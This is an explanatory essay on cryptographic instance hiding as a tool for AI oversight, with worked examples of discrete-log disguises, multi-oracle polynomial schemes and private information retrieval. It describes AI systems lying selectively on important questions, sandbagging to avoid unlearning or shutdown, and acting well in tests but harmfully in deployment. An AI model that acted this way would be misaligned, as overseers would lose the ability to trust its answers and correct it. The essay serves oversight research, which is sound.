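# Instance hiding and whether a queried AI can tell which question matters

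## Why an overseer would want to hide the question

Instance hiding is a cryptographic technique for getting an answer from a powerful party without revealing the question. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, described it in the late 1980s using two players, A and B. A has an input x and wants to know f(x), but cannot compute it. B can compute f and will return f(y) for any y that A sends. A wants to turn x into a disguised y, so that she can work out f(x) from the reply while B cannot work out x.

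Instance hiding was studied as a way to compute with encrypted data, but the same set-up matters for the oversight of AI systems for a different reason. B, the party being queried, might be an AI that nearly always answers truthfully but lies when a false answer benefits it. To do that, it has to recognize which questions give it that opportunity.

### A small average error, and where it falls

Suppose a trained AI answers 1,000,000 training questions and gets 0.1% of them wrong. That error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose also that something important depends on 1,000 of the questions. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, about one of the important answers will be wrong, but if the AI picks its errors, all of the important answers could be wrong with the same score of 99.9%.

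If a fraction p of the questions are important, an average error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/p on the important ones, capped at 100%. For example, if the average error rate is 0.1% and 10% of the questions are important, at most 1% of the answers to important questions can be wrong, which is a useful guarantee. If only 0.1% of the questions are important, the same average error rate means that all of those answers could be wrong.

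The overseer often can't measure the error on the important questions separately, because she doesn't have the answers, which is why she is asking. Spot-checking answers from the full set of questions is little better. A random sample of 1,000 answers will contain one wrong answer on average, and about 37% of the time it will contain none.

Research on AI debate shows how much this can matter. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hoping that honesty would be the best way to win. Since no real system plays perfectly, they also hoped that the errors in nearly perfect play would be innocent, such as a missed argument, and not deliberate attempts to mislead. They called this hope "far from a solid argument".

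In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch an argument, which doesn't rely on hiding the question, that an AI research agent confined to an offline datacentre will not sabotage its developer's research. Debate training, if it works, limits the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong. Since nobody can tell which outputs those are, they assume that every error does as much damage as it could and that the errors may be coordinated. The agent is then safe only if sabotage takes more bad actions than the error rate allows before the datacentre's next reset. They call the number of bad actions needed for an unacceptable outcome Z. For a question like "is this bridge design safe?", Z is 1, and the argument gives no protection. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in high-stakes settings.

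They do, however, find it plausible that human judges miss severe errors less often, so the errors that judges do miss would be inconsequential. That may well hold for clumsy mistakes, but it is harder to see why it would hold for a system that deliberately chooses errors the judge is likely to miss.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, construct a debate protocol in which honesty is the best policy on each individual question. They point out that the best earlier protocol leaves debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Their protocol requires that a claim break down into sub-claims with some slack between them. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. If a debater says that two thirds of the papers do, when fewer than half do, she has misreported at least one paper in six. An opponent who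 picks at random from the papers she counted as supporters then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

Now suppose she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false report could be giving her the majority, and her opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, a debater who relies on such a narrow margin loses. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such cases. A bridge that stands only if each of its 400 joints holds leaves no margin for error, since one false "yes" about a joint makes the verdict wrong. Safety questions are often like this, which is a reason to look for another kind of protection.

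### A motive and a way to recognise the moment

A *policy* is the rule a trained AI uses to map its input to an answer, possibly with some randomness. A *target question* is one whose answer the overseer needs and on which a dishonest policy would have an incentive to lie. A *decoy question* is one she asks alongside the target, often already knowing the answer. *Selective lying* is generally answering truthfully but answering falsely on the questions the policy recognises as targets.

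Selective lying therefore requires a motive and a means of recognition, which can come from different places. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is right about 90% of filings drawn at random from the population. But the vendor may have built in a secret list of favoured people whose filings always pass, or it may charge tax evaders to tell them how to respell their street addresses so that the model clears them ("East 64th Street" as "E 64th St.", for example). In both cases the motive is entirely the vendor's, and the model only has to recognise a name or a spelling. A few hundred favoured names among millions of taxpayers would not noticeably change the model's 90% accuracy.

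A language model's motive to underperform can come from the prompt. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) defines *sandbagging* as strategic underperformance on an evaluation to avoid interventions such as unlearning (training that removes a capability), deployment restrictions, or shutdown. Cues about the consequences of its answers can be enough to make a model sandbag, even if it wasn't previously trained to deceive.

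*Propensities Please* (2026) includes a test built on such cues. It gives models data-analysis questions, either plain or after a note that presents them as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation. According to the note, the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far, models with more than 10 correct answers will have their capability for sabotage removed, and the model can stay deployed by scoring low on the current question. The comparison uses only questions that each model answered correctly in the plain version, so a wrong answer after the note is hard to attribute to lack of skill.

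In that design, one note gives the AI a motive to lie and also lets it recognize the question that matters. In practice, an overseer may not know whether her AI has a motive to lie, and may have no way to remove it if it does. She has more control over whether the AI can recognize the question, because she writes the questions. Hiding the question leaves the motive in place but is meant to keep the AI from telling when to act on it.

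### Measuring how alike two questions look

Complexity theorists use the word *oracle* for a party or black box that answers queries about a function without anyone inspecting how it works. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives human judgement and an external database as examples. The word can confuse readers who move between work on debate and work on instance hiding, because in debate the oracle is usually the human judge, while in instance hiding it is the powerful party that does the computing, here the AI.

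How well a policy can tell targets from decoys depends on the *total variation distance* between what it receives in the two cases, written δ. Take the simplest possible example, in which questions differ only in whether they mention a deadline. Suppose 70% of target questions do and 40% of decoys do. Then δ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With more than two possible inputs, one looks for the set S of inputs whose probability differs most between the cases:

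δ = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|,

where P is the distribution of inputs when the question is a target and Q the distribution when it is a decoy. At δ = 0 the two look the same. At δ = 1 a perfect observer can always tell them apart.

If a question is equally likely to be a target or a decoy, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. In the example that is 65%, which the guesser reaches by saying "target" whenever a deadline appears. The value of δ also limits selective lying, since no policy's rate of lying on targets can exceed its rate on decoys by more than δ.

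An overseer can lower δ by writing deadlines into 70% of her decoys, which removes this difference. But real questions differ from decoys in many other ways, and δ covers all of them, including the ones she has not thought of.

### Four things an overseer might hide

A city engineer asks an AI whether the design for a road bridge is safe. The AI's policy favours passing a bad design if it can do so unnoticed. The engineer might try to hide at least four different facts from the AI, and hiding one can leave the others exposed.

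She might hide the content of the input (the spans, loads and grades of steel) so that the AI does the calculation without learning which design it is for. Instance hiding in the strict sense does this. *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) gives protocols in which the messages between the querier and any single answering party have the same distribution for all inputs of the same length, so δ between any two such inputs is 0. But the answering party still knows the function, so the AI would know that somebody is checking a bridge. If the engineer runs such checks only when a bridge is about to be built, the choice of function reveals the target.

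She might instead leave every design readable and hide which one matters. She could submit 100 designs in random order, 99 of them from old files whose verdicts she knows. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) uses a cryptographic version of this method. A verifier shuffles real encrypted messages among test messages drawn from the same distribution, so that even someone who knows what each message contains can do no better than chance at locating the real ones. A prover that makes an error and still passes every test must have erred on a real message. If the real design looks just like the 99 old ones, an AI that lies about one design has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the real one. Shuffling fails if the real design is recognizable, for example because the old designs date from the 1970s and the new one specifies a steel that nobody made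 then.

Knowing which question matters is different from knowing whether the questions are a test. The AI may know that one of the hundred designs is real and have no idea which. Or it may take the whole batch for a test, because the loads are round numbers and the river has no name. In that case it answers everything truthfully, and the engineer learns only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, describes the corresponding danger of a system that behaves as its developers wish through training and evaluation and acts harmfully when specific conditions arise in deployment. Adding decoys to a test does not address this problem, since the AI waits until deployment to lie.

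Finally, the asker may want to hide what they will do with the answer. The engineer could show the full design, use no decoys, and leave out that construction starts on Monday. The test in *Propensities Please* suggests why this deserves separate attention. The data-analysis task is of the same kind with and without the note, which describes the evaluation and its consequences. Encrypting the data but keeping the note would not hide the reason to fail.

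In practice, each of these facts gives clues to the others. A named bridge over a named river suggests that the question comes from a permit application rather than an exam. An overseer who carefully hides the purpose but leaves the name on the drawings may therefore have hidden very little.

### Two techniques that protect somebody else

Two better-known methods also use ignorance to good effect, but the ignorance sits with the person asking.

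*Randomized response* is a survey technique that protects the people who answer. Suppose a highways department wants to know how many of its inspectors have ever signed off a bridge without visiting it. Each inspector tosses a coin in private, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers truthfully on tails. No single "yes" incriminates anyone. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from inspectors who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, so about 20% of inspectors have done it. The inspectors know the question, but have less reason to lie because a truthful "yes" is safe, whereas hiding a question is meant to keep the respondent from recognizing it. Randomized response also estimates only a proportion across many people, so it can't give an engineer the truth about one particular bridge.

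A *zero-knowledge proof* protects the secret of the party making a claim. *Reusable designated verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (Quach, Rothblum and Wichs, 2022) credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and describes it as a way for a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is valid without revealing anything else. For example, a construction firm might prove to a regulator that its design meets the code without showing the design. The firm knows exactly what it is proving, but this does no harm because the strength of the proof protects the regulator against a false claim.

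Plain instance hiding has the opposite strengths. As Beaver and colleagues describe it, the querier gives the answering parties no information about x but has to trust them to behave correctly, because she gets no evidence that the value she receives is right. An AI that cannot see which bridge it is judging can still be wrong about it, or lie about bridges indiscriminately. Beaver and colleagues also constructed protocols that combine the two protections, in which the provers learn nothing about x except its length, while the querier gets convincing evidence for f(x) and learns nothing else. Because provers who cannot see x cannot stop her from asking about a different input x′ of the same length, the definition allows her to learn the value of f at exactly one input of that length, which she chooses.

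## How an instance-hiding scheme works

In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian defined the game between A and B mathematically by setting limits on A's computing power and on how much B may learn. A, the *querier*, can toss coins, but her number of steps may grow only polynomially with the length of her input. If it grows as the cube, for example, going from a 20-bit input to a 40-bit one takes eight times the work. Trying every possible input would take about a million times the work, which exceeds her limit. B, the oracle, has no time limit. The two may exchange messages over many rounds, and at the end A must know f(x).

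A may be willing to reveal something about x, such as its length, so the definition includes an allowed leak, L(x). Beaver's *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (1990) defines a scheme as leaking at most L if, for any given value of L(x), the messages that B receives are statistically independent of x. Usually L(x) is |x|, the number of bits in x, so δ between any two inputs of the same length is 0. Encryption that is only slow to break doesn't meet this standard, because B has unlimited time.

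The problem is interesting because A's time is limited. Otherwise, B could send the value of f for every input of length |x|, and A could pick out the one she wanted. As Beaver points out, she would need hardly any memory, since she could copy down only the answer for her own input as the list went by. The list has eight entries for a 3-bit input and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit input.

### Hiding a logarithm from one oracle

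For some functions, A can disguise her input with simple arithmetic and undo the disguise afterwards. The standard example is the *discrete logarithm*. Take the powers of 2, starting with 2¹, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11:

2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1

The list repeats after ten steps, once every number from 1 to 10 has appeared. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 9 is sixth on the list (2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9). With such a small modulus anyone can write out the list, but when the modulus is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to find discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer.

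Suppose A wants the logarithm of 9.

1. She picks a random number r from 1 to 10, say 7.
2. She multiplies 9 by 2⁷. Since 2⁷ is 7 modulo 11, she gets 63, which is 8 modulo 11.
3. She asks B for the logarithm of 8, and B replies 3.
4. Multiplying by 2⁷ added 7 to the exponent, so she subtracts it again: 3 − 7 = −4. Exponents repeat every ten steps, so −4 is the same as 6, the right answer.

B has seen only the number 8, which could have come from 9 with r = 7, 5 with r = 9, or 1 with r = 3. For each possible input, exactly one value of r produces 8, and all ten values of r were equally likely, so the 8 gives B no reason to favour any input over another.

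B learns the base and the modulus, because A has to say which logarithm she wants. In most uses they are public anyway. Beaver also gives a version that reveals only the input's length, which determines both numbers. For an n-bit input, the modulus is the smallest prime above 2ⁿ, and the base is the smallest number whose powers run through all the non-zero remainders. For example, a 3-bit input gives modulus 11 and base 2. A sends B the length, B replies with the modulus and base, and A then proceeds as before.

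This version depends on B's honesty. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues warn in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that when later queries depend on earlier answers, a false answer can make a later query reveal more than the input's length. Suppose A's input is 5 and B falsely replies that the base is 10. The only powers of 10 modulo 11 are 10 and 1, so A will send either 6 or 5, whatever r she picks. This hides her input among only two numbers instead of the ten she expects. To be safe, she would have to check the base before using it.

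The disguise is also useful when there is nothing to hide. *Locally Random Reductions* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1997) observes that if logarithms were easy to compute for random numbers, they would be easy for every number. Anyone with a program that worked on random numbers could use it on an awkward one by first multiplying that number by a random power of the base.

### Sharing the question among several oracles

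For most functions, A has no such easy way to disguise x, and for some of them a single oracle is probably not enough, whatever method A uses. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest therefore proposed letting her consult several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. No single oracle may learn more than the allowed amount, but two oracles that pooled what they learned might be able to work out x.

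Multiplication is a simple example of the scheme, although A could do it without help. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ modulo 11, and suppose she wants f(3, 5). She picks a random direction, say (7, 2), and takes the line through (3, 5) in that direction. Its points are (3 + 7t, 5 + 2t) modulo 11. She sends the points at t = 1, 2 and 3 to three different oracles, one to each, and each oracle multiplies the two numbers it receives.

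| Oracle | Query | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 7) | 4 |
| 2 | (6, 9) | 10 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0 |

Along the line, the product is (3 + 7t)(5 + 2t), which is a quadratic in t. Three values determine a quadratic, so A can work out its value at t = 0, where she started. For any quadratic q, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). Here that gives 3·4 − 3·10 + 0 = −18, which is 4 modulo 11, and 3·5 = 15 is also 4 modulo 11.

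If the random direction is (a, b), Oracle 1 sees (3 + a, 5 + b). The 121 possible directions give 121 different queries, so Oracle 1 is equally likely to see any pair of numbers, whatever pair A started with. Oracle 2 sees (3 + 2a, 5 + 2b). This query and Oracle 3's are also uniformly random, because doubling or tripling the numbers from 0 to 10 modulo 11 only rearranges them. This works because 11 is prime. Modulo 10, doubling gives only even numbers, so 3 + 2a would always be odd, and Oracle 2 would learn that A's first number was odd.

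If Oracles 1 and 2 compare their queries, however, they can recover the secret. They subtract the second query from twice the first, which gives (20 − 6, 14 − 9) = (14, 5), or (3, 5) modulo 11. Any other pair of oracles can do the same, because two points determine the line and the oracles know how many steps from the start each point lies.

A can protect herself against two oracles working together by replacing the line with a random curve. If she hides each number with a random quadratic in t, two points no longer reveal where the curve started. But the product along the curve now has degree 4, so she needs five oracles. In general, to hide the input of a polynomial of degree d from any k oracles working together, she needs dk + 1 oracles. Beaver works through a case in which 21 queries hide two factors from any ten oracles.

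### Turning any function into a polynomial

The same method works for any function that A can write as a polynomial of low degree, and it turns out that this includes every function with a yes-or-no answer. Take the function f that is 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 for the inputs 100, 010, 001 and 111. For the input 100, the product x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) is 1, and for every other string of three bits it is 0. Adding up one such product for each of the four inputs gives

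P = x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) + (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

P agrees with f on all eight bit strings, but it also has a value when x₁ is 3 or 7, so A can use inputs that aren't bit strings. No variable appears twice in the same product, so the degree is at most the number of bits, which is 3 here. A therefore needs four oracles.

Suppose her input is 101, for which f is 0, and her random direction is (2, 5, 3). Working modulo 11 again, she gets these replies:

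| Oracle | Query | Value of P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5, 4) | 4 |
| 2 | (5, 10, 7) | 1 |
| 3 | (7, 4, 10) | 7 |
| 4 | (9, 9, 2) | 5 |

For a cubic q, the starting value is q(0) = 4q(1) − 6q(2) + 4q(3) − q(4). Here that equals 16 − 6 + 28 − 5 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11, the correct value.

Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum proved in this way that every function has an instance-hiding scheme with |x| + 1 oracles that reveals at most |x| to each of them. If the answer is longer than one bit, A treats each bit of it as a separate yes-or-no function. The theorem holds however hard f is. For a hard function with a 100-bit input, P might have 10³⁰ terms, but A never has to write it down, because the oracles evaluate it. She only chooses a line, calculates 101 points on it and combines 101 replies, and these steps are the same for every function with 100-bit inputs.

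### Getting by with fewer oracles

A can reduce the number of oracles from 101 to 100 by running the scheme twice, once as if her first bit were 0 and once as if it were 1. The first bit is then a constant in each run, which lowers the degree by one, and she keeps the result of the run that matches her real input. Fixing ten bits saves ten oracles but takes 1,024 runs. Since the number of runs doubles with each fixed bit, A can feasibly fix only about log|x| bits, or a constant multiple of that.

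Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Security with Low Communication Overhead*, reduced the number of oracles much further. Suppose the input has 16 bits, so that the basic scheme needs 17 oracles. A divides the bits into four blocks of four. For each of the 15 ways to choose one or more bits from a block, she calculates the product of the chosen bits. This gives her 60 numbers in place of the original 16. Any product of the original bits is now a product of at most four of the new numbers, with no more than one from each block. The product of all 16 bits, for example, now has degree 4 instead of 16. She hides the 60 numbers along a random line, as before, and needs only five oracles.

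Splitting an n-bit input into blocks of about log n bits reduces the number of oracles to about n/log n. Larger blocks reduce it further but make the messages longer. With a 1,000-bit input and blocks of 10 bits, A needs 101 oracles and sends each of them about 100,000 numbers. With blocks of 20 bits, she needs 51 oracles but sends each of them more than 50 million numbers. If she puts the whole input into a single block, the degree falls to 1 and two oracles are enough, but each query would contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, far too many to send.

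### What the theorem assumes about the oracles

The oracles in the theorem have unlimited computing power, which they need because A asks them for values of P rather than f. An oracle that could compute whether 101 has an odd number of 1s might not be able to evaluate P at (3, 5, 4).

The oracles also have to answer correctly. If Oracle 1 in the multiplication example had replied 5 instead of 4, A would have calculated 3·5 − 3·10 + 0 = −15, or 7 modulo 11, without noticing the error.

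Finally, the oracles have to be separate. Each has a private channel to A, and while the scheme is running, no oracle can communicate with another or see another's queries. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but this doesn't help them in the schemes above, because all the randomness is in the direction that A later picks in secret.

*Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports that two oracles are enough for any yes-or-no function if they can't coordinate, even beforehand. Each oracle can then keep a secret from the other. Beaver explains the idea with a simplified scheme. Oracle 1 holds a random string, say 011. Oracle 2 holds a table of all the values of f, reordered so that the value for each input is at the position you get by flipping that input's second and third bits, where Oracle 1's string has a 1. Suppose A wants f(101). She gets the string 011 from Oracle 1, flips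 the second and third bits of her input, and asks Oracle 2 for the entry at position 110. Oracle 1 learns only that her input has three bits, and Oracle 2 sees only a random position.

In the simplified scheme, Oracle 2 sees the answer, and if it knows f, it may be able to work out the string by comparing its table with the original. The full scheme therefore splits the string and the table each into two random-looking parts and gives each oracle one part of each. But the protection would still disappear if the oracles compared their secrets before A arrived. Somebody also has to give them matching secrets, which makes this kind of separation much harder to arrange than preventing them from communicating. It is also unclear whether copies of a single AI model could count as separate oracles in either sense.

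### Locally random reductions

The schemes built on lines and curves all follow a pattern that Beaver, Feigenbaum, Kilian and Rogaway named a *locally random reduction*. As *Locally Random Reductions* defines it, A wants f(x) and has access to another function, g. She uses x and a string of coin tosses r to produce queries y₁, …, yₘ, obtains g(y₁), …, g(yₘ), and calculates f(x) from these values together with x and r. The reduction is (k, m)-locally random if any k of the m queries, taken together, have the same distribution for all inputs of the same length. Both of A's steps must run in polynomial time. She may get the wrong answer for up to a quarter of the possible strings r, since she can repeat the process and take the most common result.

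If g and f are the same function, the reduction is a *random self-reduction*. The logarithm scheme with a fixed base and modulus is an example, with k = 1 and m = 1, because A asks for the logarithm of a different number. Multiplication also has one, with k = 1 and m = 3. The odd-or-even function on three bits has a (1, 4)-locally random reduction, but it isn't a self-reduction, because A asks for values of the polynomial P at points where f is undefined. P does have a random self-reduction, as does any polynomial of low enough degree over a large enough set of numbers.

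Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, describe instance-hiding schemes as a further generalisation of locally random reductions. In a locally random reduction, A writes all her queries before she sees any replies. An instance-hiding scheme can take several rounds, with later queries depending on earlier replies, and the oracles may toss coins. In Beaver's logarithm scheme, for example, A first asks for the modulus and base, then uses the reply to write her later queries. The general construction with |x| + 1 oracles needs only one round of queries and no coin tosses by the oracles, so it is also a locally random reduction.

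### Looking up an entry without saying which one

*On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, by Fortnow and Szegedy, introduces the subject with a man called Frank, who wants to consult a database without revealing his question, and asks what he could do with several copies of it. Cryptographers call this problem *private information retrieval*. The servers holding the copies don't need more computing power than Frank, because they only provide data he lacks.

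Suppose the database has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and each is a single bit:

| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Frank wants entry 5, and two servers hold identical copies of the eight entries. He tosses a coin for each entry to decide whether to put it on a list, and ends up with 0, 3, 5 and 6. He sends this list to Server 1. For Server 2, he removes entry 5 if it is on the list and adds it if it isn't, so Server 2 gets 0, 3 and 6.

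Each server counts the 1s among the entries on its list and replies with 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. Server 1 counts four and replies 0. Server 2 counts three and replies 1. The lists differ only in entry 5, so the replies would match if that entry were a 0. The replies differ, so entry 5 is a 1.

Server 1 receives a list drawn at random from the 256 possible ones. So does Server 2, because changing one item on a random list gives another random list. Neither list alone gives any information about which entry Frank wanted, but comparing the two lists reveals it.

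The scheme isn't worth using when each of the eight entries is a single bit. Frank sends eight bits to each of the two servers and gets one back from each, 18 bits in all, when he could download the whole database in eight. The scheme becomes worthwhile when the entries are long. If each entry is a million bits, the servers can do the same odd-or-even count separately for each bit position. Frank then downloads two million bits instead of eight million, and the lists he sends are still eight bits long.

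When a database has many short entries, the lists become too long. For a million entries, Frank would have to send a million bits to each server, although it takes only 20 bits to name an entry. This is much the same trade-off as putting the whole input into one block, where two oracles were enough but the queries were enormous. With 21 servers, Frank could treat the database as a function of a 20-bit input and use the polynomial method. Each server would then receive 20 numbers smaller than 23, or about 100 bits.

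Fortnow and Szegedy give a partial answer to whether two oracles can manage with short queries, covering locally random reductions in which each oracle replies with a single bit. Suppose someone knows Oracle 1's reply to a query y. Since Oracle 1's queries have the same distribution for every input, for any input x there are coin tosses that lead A to send y. With those coin tosses, she also sends some query y′ to Oracle 2. If the reply to y doesn't determine f(x) by itself, then f(x) depends on the one-bit reply to y′, and anyone who knows f(x) can work out that reply. A single well-chosen value of f therefore doubles the number of known replies.

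The doubling soon covers enough of the possible queries. Fortnow and Szegedy show that the values of f at a short list of inputs, at most one more than the number of coins A tosses, determine f at every other input of that length, given a short hint for each. Only a restricted class of functions can be summarised like this, and it is the same class that limits schemes with a single oracle. The argument does not apply to Frank's two-server scheme because he tosses a coin for every entry, so the list could contain nine values, more than the whole database holds.

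Fortnow and Szegedy left open how many oracles are needed to handle every function. In *2-Local Random Reductions to 3-Valued Functions*, Pavan and Vinodchandran later proved a weaker limit for two oracles that each have three possible replies. They expect extending the argument to three or more oracles to be difficult, because that would also improve the known lower bounds on the length of certain error-correcting codes.

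## What can be hidden from a single oracle, and what encryption hides from an AI

Several oracles that can't communicate are enough to hide the input of any function. But Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that no NP-hard function has a one-oracle scheme that reveals only the input's length, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* took this negative result as its starting point.

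A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that A could check quickly. Suppose a college wants to fit 200 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two exams at once. If this is possible, a working timetable proves it. If it is impossible, there is no known kind of short proof that would always show it. A function is *NP-hard* if a fast way to compute it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, and the general version of the exam problem is NP-hard.

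The *polynomial hierarchy* extends NP to questions that alternate between "is there" and "for every". The exam problem is on the first level. A second-level question is whether there is a timetable that stays free of clashes whichever ten students change courses. A third-level question is whether there is a timetable such that, whichever ten students change courses, moving five exams can remove all the clashes. If the hierarchy collapsed to the third level, every question on a higher level could be rewritten as a third-level question. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out.

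### How hiding produces short proofs

The logarithm scheme shows why the theorem holds. In the example modulo 11, A disguised 9 as 8, using r = 7, and B replied 3. Every other input could have led to the same exchange with a different r. For 5, r would have been 9, so the logarithm is 3 − 9 = −6, which is 4 modulo 10 (2⁴ = 16, which is 5 modulo 11). Someone who recorded only the 8 and the 3 could therefore find the logarithm of any of the ten numbers, given the right r for it.

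Finding the right r is as hard as finding the logarithm. But once someone supplies r = 9, anyone can multiply 5 by 2⁹, see that the result is 8, and accept that the logarithm of 5 is 4. So r is a short proof of the answer.

The same reasoning works for any one-oracle scheme that hides the input perfectly and always gives A the right answer. Given a recorded conversation for inputs of length n, every x of that length has some sequence of coin tosses that would have led A to send exactly the recorded messages, because otherwise B could rule out x from the conversation. That sequence proves the answer for x, whether it is "yes" or "no".

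Complexity theorists call the recorded conversation *advice*, a string of polynomial length that depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself. *NP/poly* is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that A can check with the help of advice, and *coNP/poly* is the same for every "no". A yes-or-no function with a one-oracle scheme belongs to both. If the exam problem had such a scheme, there would be short proofs that timetables don't exist, and short proofs of every "no" for all other problems in NP. Fortnow and Szegedy cite Yap's theorem that the hierarchy would then collapse to the third level.

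A similar limit holds for random self-reductions with several queries. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that *NP-complete* problems (the NP-hard problems that are in NP) have no random self-reduction in which A writes all her queries in advance, unless, again, the hierarchy collapses to the third level. The general scheme with |x| + 1 oracles avoids this limit because its oracles evaluate a polynomial instead of f.

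Their proof uses statistics as advice. Suppose the answer to 40% of A's possible first queries is "yes". Because the scheme hides x, this percentage is the same for every x. In a simplified version of the proof, A produces 1,000 first queries with fresh coin tosses and gives them to a powerful prover she doesn't trust. The prover can't pass off a "no" as a "yes", since she demands a short proof of each "yes". If it passes off 100 of the "yes" cases as "no", she will count about 300 instead of about 400 and reject its answers.

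A function can be hard to compute and still have such a reduction. To get the *permanent* of a square matrix, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP. But it is a polynomial of low degree, so A can hide a matrix by asking separate oracles for the permanents of several random-looking matrices.

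### Proofs that hide the question

In the schemes above, A trusts B's answer without checking it. *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* (Mu and Vasudevan, 2024) studies schemes in which a single oracle, called the prover, must also convince her. The prover has unlimited computing power but learns only the length of x. It must be able to convince A when the answer is "yes", and must almost always fail when the answer is "no", whatever it tries. x must stay hidden even if the prover breaks the rules.

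They also allow slightly imperfect hiding, where the distribution of what the prover sees is within a small total variation distance ε of one that depends only on the input's length. When A runs the proof k times and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially with k, while the leak grows to at most kε. For example, if ε is 0.001, 20 runs leak at most 0.02.

Mu and Vasudevan prove that the old limit still applies when the leak is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the input's length. Every problem with a proof that leaks this little is in both NP/poly and coNP/poly, so allowing a negligible leak doesn't help with NP-hard problems. The argument needs more care than the one for perfect hiding, because a single recorded conversation might give the wrong answer for some inputs. A suitable collection of recorded conversations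 works for all of them.

Mu and Vasudevan also show that if a problem is hard for typical inputs and has an instance-hiding proof with a fixed number of rounds, then *one-way functions* exist, at least for infinitely many input lengths. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

In the logarithm scheme, for example, one function takes A's input and her random number and returns the input together with her message, turning (9, 7) into (9, 8). Someone who could reverse this function could recover the 7 and use it with the recorded exchange to find the logarithm of 9. So if logarithms are hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse. In a proof with more rounds, A's later messages depend on the prover's replies, so Mu and Vasudevan define a further function for each round.

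A problem that is hard only for some inputs is enough if an efficient program can generate conversations like those the honest prover sees without being told the input x. The program produces the same kind of conversation for every input, so anyone who could reverse it could solve the problem for every input.

A proof can also hide the question without being zero-knowledge. Suppose A's input is a power of 2 modulo a large prime, and she wants to know whether the entry for its logarithm in a huge table is a 1. She can get the logarithm from the prover without revealing her input, then look up the entry herself. The prover learns nothing about the input, but A learns the logarithm as well as the yes-or-no answer, so the proof isn't zero-knowledge. In an idealised setting, Mu and Vasudevan prove that a problem of this kind has an instance-hiding proof but no statistical zero-knowledge proof.

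For the hard problems Mu and Vasudevan cover, hiding the question from an all-powerful prover would itself imply that one-way functions exist, so it doesn't avoid relying on computational hardness. It is more practical to assume that B's computing power is limited and use encryption that B can't break in a reasonable time.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer run a function on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. A toy version, far too weak for real use, works on single bits. A's secret key is the number 101. To encrypt a bit, she adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. She might encrypt a 1 as 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another 1 as 1 + 2 + 909 = 912. To decrypt, she divides by 101, and the bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. Here the remainders are 7 and 3, so both bits are 1.

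A server that doesn't know the key can still calculate with the encrypted bits:

- 714 + 912 = 1,626, which leaves a remainder of 10. That is even, so the result is 0, which is what adding 1 and 1 gives when only one bit is kept.
- 714 × 912 = 651,168, which leaves a remainder of 21. That is odd, so the result is 1, which is 1 × 1.

With these two operations and constants, the server can carry out any calculation on bits, but the remainders grow. If the server multiplies by 714 once more, the remainder should be 21 × 7 = 147. This is more than 101, so A gets 46 and reads the result as 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes use much larger numbers and periodically refresh the encrypted values, without decrypting them, in a slow step called *bootstrapping*.

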